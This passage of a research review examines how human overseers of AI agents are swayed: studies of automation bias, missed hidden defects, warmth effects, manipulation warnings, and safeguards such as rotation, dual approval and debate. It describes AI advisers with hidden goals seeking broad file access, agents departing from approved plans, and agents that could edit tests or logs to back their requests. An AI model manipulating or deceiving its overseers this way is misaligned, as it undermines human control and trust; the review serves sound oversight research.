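Dratsch and colleagues measured this in a 2023 experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for reporting breast scans. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had set the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

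The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rapport is a poor explanation for this, because the radiologists were responding to a rating on a scale and had no conversation with the AI.

The drop probably overstates the danger from a real product, since few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Correct suggestions may also have helped the radiologists, which would widen the gap. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that an explanation sometimes makes them trust a wrong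 recommendation more.

### Approving without looking

Some reviewers miss errors because they have stopped examining the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator loses practice and loses track of what is happening, and so is least prepared when the machine fails.

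They also describe experienced developers taking a shortcut by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This matters because users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than individual requests. Reading the plan carefully gives less protection if the agent then departs from it and nobody is watching the steps.

According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 27% of the consultants handed the whole task to GPT-4 in one or two exchanges, even though they knew that someone would evaluate their performance. Of these, 44% accepted the output without changing a word, or about 12% of all the consultants. Such short exchanges left GPT-4 little opportunity to build rapport.

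Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

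Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes where they caught it. Fixing the code may account for some of that difference, but many people also seem to have stopped looking too soon.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the checks, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be smaller, but the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

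Inattention wasn't the only reason participants missed defects. Some tested the code, but only with generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their earlier solutions had actually performed, but their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped them catch more defects, but so may practice.

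Social influence, automation bias and inattention can all lead a reviewer to click "allow" when they shouldn't. An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the cause is social influence, reviewers should catch more errors when the same advice comes in a colder tone. If it is automation bias, they should catch more when they have reason to doubt the machine's competence, even if its tone stays friendly. If it is inattention, fewer requests or more rest should help.

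### Does expertise protect?

Expertise helps, but not enough to rely on. The table shows how often people got the right result when the AI was wrong.

| Task | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists rating mammograms correctly | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Programmers finding and fixing hidden defects | 16.7% | 39.1% | 57.1% |

Even the most experienced group in each study let roughly half the errors through. The programmers rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced, so their percentages are rough. They weren't established professionals, since most described themselves as intermediate and the oldest was 35. Experience with AI agents didn't help them catch defects, but knowledge of Python seems to have helped, presumably because it let them work out for themselves what the code would do.

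The people who benefit most from AI may also be the most exposed to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the models' answers were biased. If a hospital gives such a tool to its junior doctors, its users will be less able than specialists to tell when it is wrong.

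Experts are also vulnerable just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. This is likely to be common, because people use agents partly for work they can't do themselves. The person who approves the result may be senior and capable but lack expertise in the part that needs checking.

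We can't tell from this evidence whether expertise protects people from charm. Radiologists are trained to read images, not to resist flattery, and someone who can recognise a faulty program may still feel awkward about rejecting a friendly agent's work for the fifth time. Experience with a misleading cue may help more than technical knowledge. On Freelancer.com, experienced employers were quicker than less experienced ones to stop relying on cover letters once an AI tool could write them.

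### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied an AI's warmth and measured how many errors professionals approved, so the evidence that rapport could lead a professional to approve bad work comes from other settings. The evidence that the effect would be small does too.

Some research comes close to answering this question. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares formats for the explanations a model gives physicians in radiology, but not how warm those explanations are. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Cheng and colleagues separated a warm style from agreement and found that agreement mattered much more, but their participants were judging their own quarrels, not checking anyone's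 work.

In a direct test, professional reviewers would each review work from one of two versions of the same agent, one warm and one plain. Both versions would submit the same work, including some with hidden defects, and make the same factual claims. The researchers would also need to count how much good work the reviewers rejected, since a warm agent might make them approve more of everything. Ideally the test would last for weeks, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial the appeal of a warm manner faded over a month while attachment grew.

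Such a test would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of defects from the plain agent, about the rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, and warmth raises this to 70%. Researchers would need about 350 reviews of defective work for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. They would need more if each reviewer handled several. A company whose staff already approve thousands of agent requests could collect that many quickly, though it would have to keep the planted defects out of its live products.

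## Do labels, warnings and training protect people?

Companies have to protect their overseers before anyone runs the missing experiments. Many of the available defences, from brief labels to training courses, try to make the person harder to sway and leave the AI system unchanged.

### Labels

The simplest defence is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated content they put into use. Two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass.

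*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label. Both differences could be due to chance, even though nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

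The experiment can't rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with no label ran from −1.7 to 2.0 points, so a label might remove up to about 18% of a message's influence. Older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Other experiments had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use the advice.

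Labeling an AI may weaken people's sense of closeness to it more than it weakens the AI's arguments. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can weigh without caring who wrote them. A treasured childhood memory means less coming from an AI, which had no childhood, and Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. But most of the persuasion in short conversations seems to come from argument, so a label would mainly weaken closeness, which has less influence.

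A label adds nothing for most overseers, because they already know they are dealing with an AI. It could help someone under pressure from fake accounts, as the maintainer of XZ Utils probably was, but people who create such accounts are unlikely to label them.

### Tools for checking

A label describes the source of a claim, while a checking tool helps people find out whether the claim is true. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested such a tool with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received false advice, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

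Participants whose assistant had a more conversational style found the false advice more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the "negative machine heuristic", people's assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. A conversational assistant brought this assumption to mind less, so people were less wary.

The researchers also varied how much help people got with checking answers. One group got none, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon alone didn't help. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half did when it was optional.

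Checking half the time is fairly good for a single answer about health, but someone approving their hundredth request of the day would probably check less often. In the optional group, the people who clicked may already have been more doubtful. Because all the advice was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them doubt whatever they read.

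In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that had already answered each one, correctly half the time. Some people had a neutral chatbot. Others had a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the subject further. People could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

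Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those with more trust in chatbots checked less. If a team lets its reviewers decide when to check, some may therefore always check and others never.

Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (*p* = 0.030). This is closer to an oversight decision than most evidence on warmth, because people had to accept or reject an answer whose content didn't vary with warmth. When the chatbot was right, the odds of choosing its answer rose almost as much, though not quite significantly (*p* = 0.057), so warmth may have made people more inclined to agree with it in general. Warmth didn't significantly reduce the number of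 questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, presumably because many who rejected its answer picked another wrong one.

Consulting another AI tool made people more accurate, but checking ordinary websites didn't. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions with conflicting search results and took the wrong answer options from those results. Searching should help more with simpler facts, but an auditor's questions may well be the harder kind, where a quick search turns up several plausible answers.

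### Warnings during the conversation

People who never think to check need something to prompt them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user about manipulation. The warden can't block anything, and the user can ignore its warnings.

In their study, 120 people each made four imaginary decisions with help from an AI adviser. The adviser was honest in two cases and had a hidden goal in the other two. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to set up a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. The others involved hiring, investing and choosing a business strategy. The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the user.

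| Who made the decision | Hidden goal achieved, no warden | Hidden goal achieved, with warden | Fall in honest advisers' success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| Language models | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

With human participants, the warden reduced the hidden goal's success rate by 39 points in the file-access scenario, which was the closest of the four to an approver's job. The effect was smallest in hiring, at 19 points, where it could be due to chance. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In the simulations, even the weakest wardens cut the success rate to 13.5%. This is encouraging because a company may not have a trustworthy model as capable as the one it needs to watch.

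The simulations are weaker evidence than the study with people. Wachowiak and colleagues found that any single model predicted people's decisions poorly. They also don't yet know whether people responded to the warden's advice, its alerts or just its presence.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, an interface that gives more detailed warnings. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half of them used DISARM, which showed a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM put a tag under each manipulative reply to show whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the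 tactic and the hidden aim.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The true reduction may be smaller, because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that it changed their beliefs.

A bigger problem is that DISARM took its warnings from the chatbot's own plan. The chatbot had to write down which tactic it would use before each reply, but a model that was really trying to manipulate its overseer might not provide such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs little more often than chance. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings could help, but not how to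 produce them.

The warden did work from the text alone. Its task may have been easier because it only had to detect that an adviser was pushing one option, not identify the tactic. But it might miss an agent that spent months being useful first, just as content filters had trouble with the friendly stage of a romance scam.

Even when the warnings were accurate, users still had to do most of the resisting themselves. People with DISARM went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. They rated it as much less ethical than people without DISARM did, but the two groups differed less in whether they said they planned to act on its advice.

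Depending on an AI helper may also weaken people's ability to judge. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake. Discussing each item with an AI improved their accuracy by an average of 21%. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small, and judging news differs from overseeing an agent, but it suggests that a company shouldn't expect reviewers to learn from an AI helper and then manage without it.

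### The cost of suspicion

All these defences can also make people reject good advice. People followed honest advisers less often when the warden was watching. In the hiring scenario, the warden tended to mistake an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how common manipulation is. For every 100 conversations with a manipulative adviser, the warden prevented 35 bad decisions. For every 100 with an honest one, it cost 8.6 good decisions. If the two kinds of mistake are equally costly and *p* is the share of advisers that are manipulative, the warden does more good than harm when

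35*p* > 8.6(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 20%. If only one adviser in 100 is manipulative, a bad decision has to cost about 24 times as much as a lost good one. A command that could destroy a customer database easily meets that condition, while a suggestion about the wording of a report doesn't. The 8.6 points may also overstate the harm. In the file-access scenario, people who refused an honest agent typically offered it something narrower, such as the particular files it needed, which a careful approver might do anyway.

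People's own suspicion has a similar drawback. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. This helped when the chatbot was wrong, but they were also less likely to agree with it when it was right, by nearly as much. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have rejected an answer first and then decided that the question must have been too hard for the chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more got more answers right when it was right and fewer when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was no different.

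Familiarity with AI seemed to help people tell when to trust the chatbot. Those who said they knew more about chatbots and related technology did better when the chatbot was wrong, and didn't do reliably worse when it was right. They may have differed from the other participants in other ways too, but the result suggests that overseers need to learn where a system tends to fail more than they need a general warning to be careful.

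Distrust can also spread to other systems. By the end of the DISARM experiment, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. If overseers react to one bad agent by doubting all of them, they will waste time checking sound work and may start to ignore warnings.

### Training

Security teams have spent decades teaching people to resist deception, mostly through training against phishing. A phishing email appears to come from a trusted source and tries to get someone to click a harmful link or give away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, which sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023.

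The researchers randomly assigned employees to no training or to one of four kinds of training, all of which showed a lesson immediately after someone clicked a bad link. On average, the trained groups clicked on later emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Click rates varied far more with the choice of email, from about 2% for a request to reset an Outlook password to about 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. More than half of the employees clicked on at least one link during the study. Everyone also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it months before.

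One reason is that few people took in the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who didn't finish one. The lesson may have worked, or more careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Employees who completed several static lessons had higher odds of clicking.

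Other large studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more susceptible to phishing. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a large-scale reproduction, reached a similarly negative conclusion. According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helps mainly by periodically reminding people of the threat, and employees rarely read the lesson itself. It describes phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge.

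The same is probably true of many approvals, since Anthropic's testers became less careful as a session went on. A yearly course on AI manipulation would do little to prevent that. Regular reminders might help more, though the extra caution reported in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to fade quickly.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable field trial of teaching overseers about AI manipulation in advance. Smith and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Banas and Rains of experiments in which people received a warning about persuasion, or practice in resisting it, before encountering it. The average effects were between 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations, not far below the 0.50 that DISARM achieved. This is a useful gain, because it means the typical prepared person resisted persuasion better than about 64% to 67% of unprepared people. But the experiments predate today's chatbots, and phishing training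 also looked promising in laboratory studies until researchers tested it on people at work.

The nearest test with AI used a model in place of a human user. In some of the simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues instructed this model to be cautious and look out for manipulation. This worked about as well as some of the wardens, but several wardens did better. The result probably overstates how much a lesson would help a person, because a model has its instructions in front of it every time it replies, whereas an overseer has to remember the lesson at the right moment, possibly months later.

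### What a security key does differently

Ho and colleagues think organisations would get more for their money from technical defences, such as security keys, than from training. A security key is a small device that proves a user's identity with a separate login for each website, tied to that site's address. If an email tricks someone into visiting a copy of their bank's website, the copy has a different address, so the key doesn't produce a login that works at the real bank. Password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site give similar protection, unless the user copies it across by hand.

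A security key leaves the user with no usable login to give away, even if a fake login page completely convinces them. This is a large advantage over labels, warnings and training, which all fail if the person remains convinced. But security keys protect against only some kinds of phishing, and don't stop someone from opening a harmful attachment, for example.

They also work because a machine can check definitively whether the address matches. Some oversight decisions include a question that can be checked the same way. When a coding agent asks for access to a folder, software can check whether the folder belongs to the project and refuse access if it doesn't. But it usually can't tell whether the agent has a good reason to look elsewhere, or whether an auditor should believe a model's explanation for a deleted log file.

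## Which oversight arrangements hold even if an overseer is won over?

A security key protects an account even when a fake login page has fooled its owner. A company can organise oversight in the same way, so that what an agent is allowed to do isn't decided by one person's liking for it or sense of owing it something. Auditors, banks and civil services have dealt with the human version of this problem for far longer than AI companies have. But few studies of their solutions involved people overseeing an AI, so the case for most of these arrangements rests partly on analogy.

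### Separating the conversation from the decision

One person can work with the system while another decides what to approve. The second person has never chatted with the system or received its help, so rapport, reciprocity and attachment have had no chance to form. At XZ Utils, Lasse Collin both received help from "Jia Tan" and decided how much access Tan should have.

In *The levers of political persuasion*, the best available evidence, replacing a conversation with a 200-word message would have removed about a third of the persuasive effect. That figure comes from single conversations between strangers. Separating the person who decides from the person who talks to the AI should help more when a bond has grown over months, because the decider has no such bond, but nobody seems to have measured this.

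A decider who has no bond with the agent also lacks useful knowledge about it. A developer who has spent three weeks with an agent may know that it writes good tests but mishandles dates, which someone reading one request can't know. The company also pays for a second person's time.

The arrangement fails if the agent wins over the go-between, who then argues the agent's case to the decider. This may be worse than hearing from the agent directly, since the decider probably trusts a colleague more than a program. One precaution is to have the go-between pass on the code, the logs and any concerns, but no recommendation.

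### Narrowing the channel

The person making the decision still has to read something, and the agent usually writes it. A company can require the agent to use a fixed form with a word limit and neutral wording, so that the agent has less room to charm the reader or present a large number of arguments.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. It still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinions 9.7 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI could send several messages of about 50 words each, so a form that allows only one short statement should restrict it further.

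The evidence for neutral wording comes from Yazan and colleagues' quiz, where people were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. SecureFlag, a company that trains software developers in security, advises keeping persuasive and emotional language out of safety-critical steps. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants suggest asking the model for neutral, academic replies, but they didn't test this, and a model can still omit facts selectively in a dry tone. It is safer for software to fill in as much of the form as possible, for example by taking the list of changed files straight from the code repository.

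A tight length limit also cuts out true warnings. An agent that has noticed something odd needs space to explain it, so the form could include a separate box for problems, which goes to someone who isn't deciding on the request. A short statement can still be false, such as "The bank has already approved this."

### Fixing the criteria first

Someone who likes a candidate can come to believe that the job needs that candidate's particular strengths. In a 2005 study by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people assessing applicants for police chief gave more weight to whichever qualifications the male applicant had. This bias disappeared when the assessors committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The experiment was about sex discrimination, but an overseer could bend a standard to suit a likeable agent in the same way.

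Writing down a verdict in advance doesn't seem to be enough. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In one part, each person recorded an answer and then discussed the claim with a single AI adviser, randomly assigned to argue one side. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, people abandoned that answer in 71 of 140 sessions. They had committed to an answer, but not to what evidence would change it. A reviewer who has written "no approval until someone has reversed this change in a test" has a more definite standard to apply.

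Setting criteria in advance may also reduce inappropriate deference. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people are more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe an AI system knows more than they do. Overseers can set the criteria before the system gives them a confident explanation.

Real cases offer some support. Matplotlib and the OpenJS Foundation both had relevant policies before anyone pressured them, and both held firm. Neither case shows what would have happened without the policy.

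Nobody can foresee every fault, so a fixed list of checks can miss some. The hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* passed every automatic check. A fixed list may also encourage reviewers to stop looking once they have ticked every item. An overseer who has come to trust the agent can also waive a requirement, so someone else should have the power to grant exceptions.

### Checking by another route

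A separate-channel check means confirming a request or claim by a route that the party making it doesn't control. If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, an accounts clerk can phone the supplier on a number already on file. The call can expose a fraud even if the clerk finds the email entirely convincing.

Andres Freund found the XZ back door while investigating why logins had become slow. He was studying what the software did on his own machine, and goodwill towards Tan couldn't have changed that. A romance scam victim's trial withdrawal doesn't provide this kind of independent check, because the scammers run the platform. Nor does asking GPT-4 to confirm its own analysis. According to Walsh, the researchers who studied the consultants advise checking facts outside the chat.

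The other way of checking has to provide evidence that settles the question. A bank's records can show whether a customer paid twice, but a web search may not show whether a piece of code is safe. Web searches didn't help people with the hard questions in Yazan and colleagues' quiz either.

These checks also fail if the agent can alter the second route. An agent with permission to edit the tests, the logs or the monitoring dashboard could change them to support its request, so a company has to control what the agent can edit. The main drawback of the checks is the time they take, so software should do the routine ones and leave people the ones that need judgement.

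### Rotating overseers

Two parties can keep trading favours more easily when they expect to meet again, and rotating staff makes another meeting less likely. In the late 1990s, the German government planned to use staff rotation against corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in *Staff Rotation* (1999), which appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

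Participants played 30 rounds as either a firm or a public official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could send the official up to 9 talers, a currency the players later exchanged for cash. The official received three times the amount sent and then made a decision. An honest decision gave each of them 36 talers, before counting any bribe. A dishonest one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

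An official who manipulated a decision gave up 6 talers, so the only reasons to do it were a feeling of obligation or the hope of more bribes from the same firm.

| | Same pairs throughout | New pairs every round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Decisions manipulated | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Firms offered less under rotation, and officials who received an offer were less likely to reciprocate. Later experiments broadly agree. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, also found that officials reciprocated bribes less often when they dealt with strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but that officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions because of them.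 This last result is encouraging for AI oversight. An AI agent will probably go on being helpful whoever reviews its work, so rotation would have to work by changing how the reviewer responds.

Rotating officials didn't stop corruption altogether, since they still manipulated one decision in seven. Abbink points out that people return favours even in anonymous, single-round games. Rotation also does little against persuasion within one conversation, where AI systems have shifted strangers' opinions in 14 minutes.

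There are two further problems with applying Abbink's result to AI. First, the firms and officials couldn't recognise each other, but an agent may keep notes on every reviewer while each reviewer sees it only occasionally. The software should therefore hide reviewers' identities from the agent. Second, reviewers may keep meeting the same model. Someone who moves from one team's agent to another's may find the same name and manner, and feel the same goodwill towards it.

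The main drawback of rotating overseers is lost expertise, which Abbink's experiment left out because the officials' job took no skill to learn. Financial auditing is a better test. In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit must step aside after five years, and the European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten. In a 2004 study, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared American companies with and without fraudulent accounts. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and they found no sign that it became more likely after many years. New auditors may not yet know where to look, but companies that are committing fraud may also be more likely to change auditors.

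So rotation is most useful for decisions that need little knowledge of the particular system, and could do harm where reviewers need familiarity with the system to find its faults. Some organisations rotate staff despite losing that familiarity. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes customs services that move officials between offices at regular intervals. An AI company could limit the loss by keeping one expert in place and rotating only the second approver.

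### Requiring two approvals

If an agent can win over any one approver 10% of the time, requiring two approvals seems to cut the risk to 1%. That holds only if the two approvers fail independently. If each fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.3, this comes to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

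| Correlation | Chance that both fail | Chance that the second fails if the first has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the two approvers' failures have a correlation of 0.3, both are almost four times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. A single agent that addresses both approvers raises the correlation, because an argument or a tone that works on one will probably work on the other. The correlation also rises if they read the same summary, have the same training, or talk before deciding. To lower it, a company can choose approvers with different backgrounds, give them different evidence, and have each record a decision alone.

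A second approver can also make the first one careless. If each relies on the other and the individual failure rate rises from 10% to 22%, then with a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, both fail together 10% of the time, as often as one careful approver working alone. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, independently of the other, nearly 10% will fail to get both approvals.

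These percentages are invented, and there seems to be no field trial of two-person approval for AI agents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. People judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Individual judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. When several judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. That improvement was only about three points larger than the one for individuals, so the debate seems to have helped more than the extra judges did.

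Carro and colleagues also found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, minority judges who were right switched to a wrong answer more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one. The reverse was true in mixed panels. Most of the judges were language models, so the finding may not apply to people, but it is another reason to have approvers decide before they talk to each other.

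### Adding an opposing voice

A reviewer who likes an agent may not look hard for objections to its request, so the company can give that job to someone else. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable.

In the first experiments, in 2022, short debates didn't make judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues. Researchers then let the debaters quote evidence from a text that the judge couldn't see, and compared debate with a single adviser who sometimes argued for the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both human and AI debaters this way, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) is a later experiment with AI debaters.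 The table adds results from Rahman and colleagues and from Carro and colleagues. All the judges were people.

| Experiment | Correct after a debate | Correct after one adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden texts, human debaters (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden texts, AI debaters (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| Hidden texts, AI debaters (2024) | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters (2025) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
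| Unfamiliar technologies, AI debaters (2026) | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate was usually about ten points ahead. The exception was the 2023 AI debate, where the models quoted less than half as much evidence as human debaters and often repeated themselves.

The errors in the 2024 experiment suggest why debate helps. With a single adviser, judges most often went wrong because they failed to draw out the key evidence. In debates, most errors arose because the debater defending the correct answer chose poor quotations. An opponent therefore does some of the questioning that a trusting overseer might neglect. Results also varied less from judge to judge in debates.

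Rahman and colleagues' results are the most directly relevant to an overseer who might give in. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. For people with sceptical views, the difference in accuracy between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

The newest result, from Carro and colleagues, is weaker than it looks. The reported percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and at that size the nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance. The judges who read debates also began well below the 50% that guessing would give, which left them more room to improve, and they were still right only 57.6% of the time after the debate. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and at most 100 words per turn, so the judges may have had little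 evidence.

None of these experiments made one debater charming and the other dull. An opponent can point out that an agent is flattering the reviewer, but that may not stop the reviewer from liking it. The opponent may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model, as Carro and colleagues' debaters did. An adviser whose job is to object will also object to good requests.

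Debate is also slow. Each of Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes, far too long for routine approvals. A second model wouldn't get tired, but Carro and colleagues found it an unreliable replacement for the human judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### What the law and industry guidance ask for

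The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Judging by the trials of phishing training, awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Article 14 also doesn't mention warmth, rapport or persuasion.

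The EU AI Act requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Checking separately should make them less likely to make the same mistake. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

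These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

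Industry guidance comes closer to the problem of an overseer who gives in. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the ninth, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", as cases where "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". It presents all ten risks as having already happened and names an incident for six of them, but not for this one.

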